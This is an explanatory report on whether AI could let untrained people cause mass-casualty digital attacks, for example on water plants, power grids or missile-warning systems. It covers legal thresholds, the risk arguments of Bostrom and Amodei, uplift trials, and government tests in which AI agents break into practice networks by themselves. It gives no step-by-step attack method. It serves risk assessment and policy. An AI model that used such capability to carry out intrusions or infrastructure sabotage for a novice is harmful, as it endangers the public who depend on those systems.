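# Could AI let untrained people cause mass casualties by digital means?

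## What counts as a mass-casualty attack by digital means?

A mass-casualty event is a single event that kills dozens of people or more, and a mass-casualty attack by digital means is one that someone causes through computers. The attacker sends commands or false information to machines and people that can already do great harm, such as the pumps of a water plant, the breakers of a power grid, a weapon, or the officers who watch for incoming missiles, rather than building a bomb or growing a germ. For a long time, people worried mainly about states doing this, because states have trained hackers and the patience to use them. Now that AI models can write attack code and run long operations by themselves, people also worry about attackers who have neither.

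Such attacks differ enormously in how much harm they could do and in who could stop them. For example, an intruder could change the settings on a water pump's programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates physical equipment. An operator who noticed could run the pump by hand until a technician fixed the controller. Something similar happened in November 2023 at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where staff switched to manual operation and nobody was hurt.

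A false signal in the satellites and radars that watch for a nuclear attack could also cause mass casualties. If analysts cannot rule it out, the warning reaches a head of state who may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the warning went all the way up to President Boris Yeltsin, who held his fire. The incident was not an attack, but it shows how far a mistaken signal can travel. An amateur might conceivably reach a pump but would struggle to kill dozens of people with it. A missile-warning system would be much harder for an amateur to reach, but a false warning could lead to far more deaths.

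### Where the line lies

Dozens of deaths is a lower threshold than most definitions of catastrophe in writing on AI, but close to the one in California law. The state's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". The act, archived in the AI policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft, which a State Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

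New York also lowered its threshold. Its RAISE Act of December 2025 defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amending text published by the New York State Senate uses California's definition almost word for word, including the threshold of 50 people. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

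Under both acts, serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an attack that put 60 people in hospital and killed none would meet the threshold. A disaster that caused only material damage would also qualify, so the acts cover more than mass-casualty events.

They are much narrower in another respect. Expert-level assistance from a model counts only if it goes towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a novice sabotages a power grid with a model's help, approving every command, and 60 people die, neither clause applies on a plain reading. The cyberattack clause would apply if the novice gave the model a one-sentence instruction and left it to do the rest unsupervised. A further clause covers models that evade the control of their developer or user.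 A court would have to decide whether a model that helps someone trick a state into launching a nuclear weapon has assisted with its "release".

Both acts also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk, which might require another law.

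OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to decide when a model needs special safeguards, covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. If hackers attacked a plant and killed 200 people, the attack would be well above California's threshold but well below OpenAI's.

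In May, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical cyber level. The dangers listed at that level include a lone actor who hacks military or industrial systems.

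Academic writers use still higher figures. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, and class a regional power cut as a local risk. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an attack on a power grid and still disagree about whether it is "catastrophic", so it is safer to give the number of deaths.

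### Who counts as a novice

A novice here is a person with no training in hacking, weapons or industrial engineering, and no organisation behind them. The biological and chemical part of OpenAI's framework uses "novice" for someone better prepared, anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The cyber part does not mention novices. Its High level, one below Critical, covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Such a model could be far more useful to professional criminals than to a beginner, so knowing that a model has reached a cyber threshold is not enough to tell how much it would help a novice.

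In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, devised a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC) for attackers in general. It runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers, to OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale in nine models of AI-assisted attacks. In these models, OC1 attackers send phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords). OC2 attackers steal data with passwords they have bought, and OC3 attackers encrypt companies' files and demand a ransom. OC4 attackers sabotage infrastructure, and OC5 attackers spy on states.

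A novice is at the bottom of this scale, and arguably below it, since a hobbyist has at least practised. Murray and colleagues left OC1 attacks on critical infrastructure out of their model as unrealistic, because hobby hackers generally cannot attack such targets. AI would therefore have to raise a novice from OC1 or lower to roughly OC4. OC4 is approximate because the modellers chose to put infrastructure sabotage there, and a badly protected plant may take less capability to attack than a well-protected one.

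RAND's scale grades operations, and people only by extension. Before AI, this distinction hardly mattered, because an operation was about as good as the people who ran it. But if an AI model conducted the whole operation for a novice, the operation could be OC4 even though the novice knew no more than before.

### The machines and the tools

Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT), which includes PLCs, controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. An attack on a utility's IT can cost it a lot of money, but an attacker has to affect OT to do physical damage. In both infrastructure scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the attackers break into the IT network first and move from there into OT.

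An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not allow. Intruders can also get in without one, by using a stolen password or a factory password that nobody changed.

An AI agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps by itself towards a given goal. For a novice, this is a large advantage over a chatbot, which supplies commands that the novice has to type in, and the novice may not understand the error messages that come back. An agent enters the commands itself, processes any errors and tries something else, perhaps hundreds of times.

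Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, so its size depends on what those tools are. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices in biology compared with the tools available in 2021. Murray and colleagues use as their baseline a world where attackers have no AI, or none that helps them. A new model would probably show a much smaller uplift if it were compared with last year's model instead.

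Murray and colleagues also distinguish efficacy uplift (each attack is more likely to succeed), volume uplift (an attacker can launch more attacks) and target uplift (an attacker can go after larger and better-defended victims). Someone who wants to kill dozens of people needs target uplift most. Volume uplift that let an attacker send a hundred times as many phishing emails would be a serious problem for banks, but the emails alone would not physically hurt anyone.

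### Five steps from intrusion to deaths

Chin complains that writing on AI catastrophe seldom lays out, step by step, how a system would get from what it can do now to mass harm. His remedy is to trace a path from a hazard (a model with a dangerous capability) through an event to its consequences. For digital attacks, most of the difficulty lies between the hazard and the event. Any digital route has to complete five steps:

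1. Get in. The attacker gains access to a device or network, or finds a way to put a false signal in front of a sensor or a person.
2. Reach a system that moves something physical or informs a decision. An office laptop does neither.
3. Know what to command or fake. Somebody who can change any setting in a plant still has to know which change is dangerous, and a fake warning has to look right to people who study real ones for a living.
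4. Get past safety devices and human operators. Relief valves open and automatic trips shut machines down. An operator can go over to manual, and an officer can decide that a warning makes no sense.
5. Cause mass harm before anyone recovers control.

The Aliquippa intrusion and the 1995 warning both ended at step four. The Aliquippa intruders got in and reached a controller before staff took back control of it. No attacker caused the 1995 warning, which passed every technical check between the radar and the president before a person stopped it.

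The arithmetic of a chain like this is simple and rather important. If each step has some chance of success, given that the earlier ones have worked, the chance of the whole attack is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

With even odds at every step, P is about 3%. If AI made breaking in certain, P would double but still be only about 6%. P can never exceed its smallest factor. If safety devices and operators stop all but one attempt in a thousand, P is at most one in a thousand, even with perfect hacking. A model's score on hacking tests, which mostly cover the early steps, is therefore a poor guide to the risk of deaths until somebody has examined the later steps.

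Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, many attempts together can make a success likely. If a thousand people each make one independent attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate risk from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. AI can affect any of these factors.

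Their models also require every step to succeed, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since real attacks can partly succeed. They measure harm in dollars and mention loss of life only as a possibility, mainly where attackers target critical infrastructure, so their results are not estimates of deaths.

### Three kinds of harm

Digital attacks could kill in three ways, and "before anyone recovers control" means something different in each.

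Direct physical harm comes from the equipment itself, through an explosion, a release of toxic gas, a collision or poisoned water. The victims are near the machine and die soon after the attack, and an investigator can count them. The attacker has to cause the harm before operators or automatic shutdowns prevent it, and may have seconds or hours to do so.

Deaths from lost services occur when, for example, the power goes out and people who depend on medical devices at home run out of battery, or a hospital loses its computers and treats patients too late. These deaths can continue for days or weeks unless repair crews or backup generators restore service first. The dead are mostly people who were already frail, and many appear only in statistics, as deaths above the expected number. This makes the toll hard to count accurately and easy to overstate or understate.

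A digital attack can kill indirectly by provoking a war. The attacker creates a false signal, or an intrusion that a government misreads, and armed forces do the killing, so the attacker need not control any weapon. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation if nobody intended the wider conflict. The worst case involves nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and rules through which a state orders, releases or holds back its nuclear weapons. Once missiles are launched, recovery may be impossible, and millions could die.

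Chin's distinction between first-order effects and the second-order effects that follow from them fits this division fairly well. Direct harm is a first-order effect, while most deaths from lost services and war are second-order effects. But Chin describes second-order risks as unintended, and an attacker might cut the power because people will die without it, or fake a warning in the hope of starting a war.

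## Why might better AI put mass killing within reach of ordinary people?

The fear that novices could use AI to kill on a large scale rests on an older argument about who wants to kill and who is able to:

1. Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers.
2. Few people are able to.
3. Most of those who want to lack the skill, so hardly anyone is both willing and able.
4. AI supplies the skill.
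5. Therefore more of the willing become able.

According to Grey and Segerie, every kind of AI misuse may let a single motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. This could put mass killing within reach of more people even if nobody becomes more violent and the AI has no bad intentions of its own.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on how many deaths count as "mass". In July 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry into a crowd, which took no special skill. If the threshold is dozens of deaths, lack of skill was never much of a barrier, and AI adds one more method to several that already exist. The argument is much stronger for thousands or millions of deaths, which an attack like the one in Nice could not cause. Most of the disagreement is about whether lack of skill is what stops people, and whether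 AI supplies that skill.

### From a quip about IQ to the "disturbed loner"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, summarized the argument in a quip known as Moore's Law of Mad Science: the lowest IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The quip was circulating by 2015. Nobody has measured any such minimum IQ.

Taken literally, though, it shows how a slow, steady fall in the skill required could rapidly increase the number of capable people. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so roughly one person in 32,000 scores above 160, or about 250,000 people worldwide. If the minimum fell by one point every 18 months, it would drop from 160 to 145 in about 22 years, and some 11 million people score above 145. After about another 22 years it would reach 130, and the number would be about 180 million. IQ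 is a poor measure of what a mass killer needs, which may include money, materials, patience and nerve.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery and he could not have explained the danger to them without giving it away. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects that nihilists,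 extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". They are a tiny share of humanity, but among billions there will always be some, so someone will use any method that is easy enough. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states greatly extend policing and global governance. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

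A weapon that does more harm with each use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make or use. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities might well survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. By the same reasoning, attacks on water plants would have to become extremely easy and succeed many times to do damage on this scale, while a single false warning could do it by starting a nuclear war.

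A thought experiment cannot show that any real technology is developing this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is moving towards easy nukes. The limited spread of real nuclear weapons gives his doubt some support. As Bostrom points out, only nine states had them more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and no group outside government is believed ever to have had one.

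Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He published the essay on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). He adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. A "disturbed loner" can carry out a school shooting but not release a plague. AI would give the loner the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons for restraint. Amodei suspects that there are many such loners, and that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

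Amodei acknowledges exceptions to the negative correlation between ability and motive. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. There is also evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against the correlation. Amodei replies that if an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, however ability and motive are related in the general population. This is statistically sound, but it makes his claim hard to test, because we can't tell from today's attackers who would attack if ability no longer mattered. His main support is that less able people commit crimes that require little ability, such as school shootings, but he cites no data. Transformer's *How worried should we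 be about AI biorisk?* also finds that similar warnings about biology rest on limited evidence.

### Why hacking looks like the purest case

Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned some 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass destruction "widely within reach of individuals or small groups". Nuclear weapons needed rare raw materials and protected information, but Joy expected these new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities.

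Software fits his description better than any of the three. Someone who wants to make a germ has to buy supplies and do delicate laboratory work, whereas a hacker needs a computer and an internet connection. If an attack consists only of code and commands, skill is nearly all that a novice lacks.

Code is also free to copy, so a million people can have an exploit the same day one expert writes it. Open-weight AI models, whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, can spread the same way. Bostrom's Szilard could hope that governments would confiscate the batteries, but no government could confiscate every copy of a file.

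Naveen Krishnan (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, applies the argument to hacking in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*. He discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected companies. By his account, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find ways of taking over computers remotely, and had working exploits the next morning. He compares this with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, for which the DarkSide gang needed experienced operators, a stolen password and a large criminal infrastructure to collect the ransom. He argues that a "motivated amateur" with a model like Mythos could carry out such attacks much faster.

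Krishnan also thinks hacking tools now spread faster. A state's best tools used to take years or decades to reach criminals, because somebody had to steal or leak them and others had to learn to copy them. He thinks a single model release could now give criminals such tools. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

All of this concerns breaking into computers, however. Krishnan concedes that no exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. His comparison with the bomb fails here because a bomb contains the energy that kills, while an attacker using code has to find that energy in a chemical plant, a weapon or somebody else's army. Anyone with one of Bostrom's easy nukes could destroy a city, but someone who has taken control of a computer may be unable to hurt anybody. Amodei thinks his argument extends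 to hacking, but he calls cyberattacks "much less likely to kill people" than biological attacks and gives this as one reason for writing mostly about biology.

### A worked example

A simple formula keeps the spread of skill apart from the chance that an attack kills:

Expected events a year = capable people × share who would try × chance of gaining control × chance that control becomes mass death

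The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. In every row, one capable person in a million is willing to try and makes one attempt a year, and one attempt in ten gains control of a system that matters.

| Capable people | Chance that control becomes mass death | Expected events a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 10 million years |
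| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 1 | 1 year |

With 10,000 capable people, the expected number of willing attackers is 0.01, so in most years nobody tries. Bostrom similarly remarks that it would not be very alarming for a handful of states to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such states would choose to. With 100 million capable people, there are 100 attempts a year, and ten gain control. How often those ten intrusions lead to a mass killing, whether once in a thousand years or once a year, depends entirely on the chance that an attacker who gains control goes on to cause mass death.

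The estimate multiplies its factors, so the same proportional change in any of them has the same effect. In the table, the jump from 10,000 to 100 million people changes the result more than the change in lethality does. But once AI has spread the skill that widely, the number of people can rise only about 80-fold before it includes everyone in the world, and a one-in-ten chance of gaining control can rise at most tenfold. The chance that control leads to mass death could plausibly be one in ten, one in ten thousand, or lower still. It depends mostly on engineering and on how people respond, because an attacker must know what to command, get past safety devices and operators, and do the harm before anyone recovers control. AI can help with knowing what to command, but it cannot stop a purely mechanical relief valve from opening.

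Even very good safety systems would not be enough in the extreme case. If all eight billion people were capable of an intrusion and every attempt gained control, there would be 8,000 intrusions a year. If safety systems kept the chance of mass death to one in ten thousand per intrusion, there would still be 0.8 such events a year on average.

The share of people who would try is the least certain of these numbers. It should be higher for an attack meant to kill dozens than for one meant to end civilisation, because more people want the former. If Amodei is right, it also rises as skill spreads. Suppose one in ten million experts is willing, but one in a million members of the public is. Going from 10,000 capable experts to 100 million capable members of the public would then multiply the number of willing attackers by 100,000, rather than by the 10,000 in the table. The astronomer Milan Ćirković,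 in a reply to Bostrom, proposes reducing the share of people who would try by deradicalising them.

There are several reasons to think that attempts would not succeed or fail independently of each other, so the average that the formula gives probably does not describe a trickle of separate events.

One reason is that many targets share the same flaws. Krishnan points out that a flaw in a popular email program may come from free software that dozens of other applications also use. If attackers found such a flaw in industrial equipment, they could hit many plants on the same day. An average of 0.001 plants hit per year could mean one plant every thousand years, or 100 plants at once every 100,000 years. The simultaneous attack would be much harder to deal with because there would not be enough repair crews and spare parts for every plant.

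Attackers also copy each other. Bostrom expects that after one easy nuke went off, everyone would think of setting one off as something a person could do. The share of people who would try could jump after the first successful attack.

Would-be attackers would also depend on the same few AI models and face similar safety devices, so their attempts would tend to fail for the same reasons. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of mass death might mean that one intrusion in ten thousand works, or that there is one chance in ten thousand that the method works at all. In the second case, either nearly everyone who gains control succeeds or nobody does, and if the method cannot work, a hundred million people trying it are no more dangerous than one. If it does work, defenders may or may not have time to block it after the first attack.

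### Objections and replies

Critics of the argument often say that skill is only one barrier among many, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a good example. It was willing, organised and more skilled than any novice. It had trained scientists and, as Bostrom notes, sought both nuclear and biological weapons. Yet its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin killed 14 people, too few to count as a mass-casualty event in this report.

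Amodei draws the opposite lesson from Aum. The cult tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, and he attributes its failure to a lack of expertise and resources. He thinks AI could further reduce how much of both an attacker needs. His argument applies well to breaking into a computer system, because there are no materials to obtain and an AI agent can do much of the patient work. It applies much less well to what comes after the break-in, because a novice cannot easily rehearse on a real plant without being noticed, and two plants of the same kind may have different equipment and settings.

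Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who want to kill may not choose the methods AI makes available, though he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Biological weapons might infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular victims, and do not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Making them would also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

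Some of these drawbacks disappear in a digital attack. The attacker can stay at home, cannot be infected, and can leave much of the tedious work to an AI agent. But somebody who fantasises about combat may find changing a pump's settings unsatisfying, and may not trust a method that could easily do nothing. Guns and vehicles are familiar, and their effect is immediate.

Amodei also observes that killers seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s and often imitated famous predecessors, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. He knows of no technological change that would explain the shift. If he is right, a method can be available for a long time without anyone using it, so the share of people who would try may stay close to zero even as more people become able to. But one well-publicised success could start a new fashion.

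Amodei nevertheless considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for no reason, and a rare one has to appear only once. He also points to ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers, who were prepared to spend a great deal of time and effort. The hijackers are good evidence that some people will work patiently towards mass murder, but they had an organisation behind them, which a novice does not. They also used knives and airliners, so they are rather poor evidence that such people prefer advanced technology. Amodei would bet against biological attacks happening the instant they become widely possible, but he worries about what could happen over several years, across millions of people.

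Ready-made hacking tools provide the closest historical test of whether better tools let amateurs kill many people. Metasploit, a collection of exploits for security testers that anyone can download for free, has been available since 2003. In 2017 an anonymous group, the Shadow Brokers, leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of malicious software that, according to Krishnan, shut down hospitals, crippled shipping companies and did $10 billion of damage. Amateurs have therefore had professional tools for years, and in 2017 they gained access to some of the best in the world, but no amateur is known to have killed dozens of people with them.

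People who take the AI argument seriously can answer that a toolkit is little use to someone who cannot choose the right tool, adapt it to the target or work out why it failed. Its exploits also stop working as system owners fix the flaws. An AI agent can choose and adapt the tools, and a model like Mythos can find new flaws once the old ones are fixed. The leak partly supports this answer. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so the most damaging uses of the leaked tools came from states, which already had skilled hackers.

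This explains why toolkits did not turn novices into capable attackers, but not why outbreaks that disabled so many organisations at once killed so few people, if any. The low death toll is only weak evidence that attackers who gain control of systems are unlikely to cause mass death, because neither attack was designed to kill. Someone who had chosen the targets for that purpose might have done much more harm.

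A last objection is that AI also helps defenders, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for the people who fix them. Krishnan agrees this may be true in the long run, but argues that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all, and that most water utilities and hospitals cannot afford the staff to do so quickly. Amodei is more hopeful that investment could let defence keep up. Better software security would mainly reduce the chance that an attacker gains control. If it cut that chance from one in ten to one in a hundred, the worst row of the table would fall from one mass killing a year to one every ten years.

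## How much does AI help someone who cannot hack?

AI increases the number of people who could carry out a digital attack only if it lets people who cannot hack do so. Researchers test this in two ways. In an uplift trial, they give some people an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets. In a capability test, they have a model attack a practice target by itself, which suggests what a novice might achieve by handing over the whole job. The largest randomised trial so far used 2025 chatbots and found little uplift. In capability tests since then, AI agents have completed exercises that nearly everyone in that trial failed, which suggests that the uplift is now larger.

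Most of these studies use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof.

### A trial with the chatbots of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to run a trial of how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. RAND gave half of them access to AI and put the other half in control groups. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

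Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

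The differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced them. Chance can easily produce a gap of 18 points in a small group. For example, if 20 out of 40 novices finished with AI and 13 out of 40 without it (invented numbers, but a plausible size for such a trial), the gap would be 17.5 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +39, so AI could have helped a great deal or not at all.

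The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because if nearly everyone fails, a trial cannot show whether the AI was useless or got people halfway. Aguirre and colleagues did find signs of partial help, since novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to carry on. That matters even if few finish, because a beginner who would have given up after ten minutes may keep trying for weeks.

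Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison includes only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed and make the benefit look smaller than it was. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of those with AI had a model decline a request at least once.

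### The same challenges with an agent doing the work

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. RAND's prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to get past processes that had stopped responding.

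In the 2025 trial, participants acted on a model's advice. In the retest, Claude Code carried out the attack itself, so nobody had to relay commands and error messages. The retest also used newer, better models. Because RAND changed both the model and how it was used, the retest can't show how much each change contributed.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what was out of reach for novices and fairly technical users a year earlier. They think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This is a big change for amateurs, who were nicknamed "script kiddies" because they ran attack programs written by others. Claude Code writes the program for them on demand.

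The retest supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. It had no human participants, so nobody observed a novice choosing a target, installing the agent or noticing that it had gone wrong. RAND's researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and what success would look like. The targets were vulnerable by design, and no defender was there to detect and stop the attack. Not every success started from scratch, either. In one instance, a model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the same target, which Sperisen and colleagues see as a new danger for organisations that only partly clean up after an intrusion.

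Even so, the retest makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to what a novice can do now. Anyone who can install a program and wants to misuse it may now be able to attack badly protected systems without training in hacking.

### How fast AI is getting better at hacking alone

AISI tracks this with a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, though the model may take more or less. AISI follows the method of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. Testers give a model many tasks of different lengths and find the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

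If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months:

Horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if the doubling time d is eight months, and almost sixfold if d is 4.7 months. AISI's estimate of d fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. The earlier estimate appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that the length of tasks models could complete in half of their attempts had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

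Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have become about 50 minutes by May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and each was estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, but no plausible correction would bring 50 minutes close to eight hours.

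AISI cautions that it timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest. It also cautions that it has only six long tasks and has timed few experts on them. But the trend before Mythos does not depend on any one model, since leaving one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's figures for software tasks imply almost the same doubling time, 4.2 months.

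AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task, so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. An attacker has no reason to keep to this limit, so the published horizons understate what the models can do. But the tasks are self-contained puzzles, and a real intrusion requires an attacker to link many such tasks.

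### From "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

AISI tests models on longer attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. The attacker has to explore it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

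In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on defending computer networks. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that both OpenAI models had solved it.

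| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
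| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 11 uninterrupted runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 runs |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range with simulated industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

With a success rate of three in ten, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can keep trying on "The Last Ones" because the range has no active defenders and a model loses no points for actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, a clumsy first attempt might alert someone who blocks the next four. The attacker also starts inside the network on this range, whereas a real attacker would first have to break in.

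Zero Energy is much more realistic. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models received only a goal, so they had to find their own way through the network, and they built or repaired tools as they went. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and prices in this range would stop very few would-be attackers.

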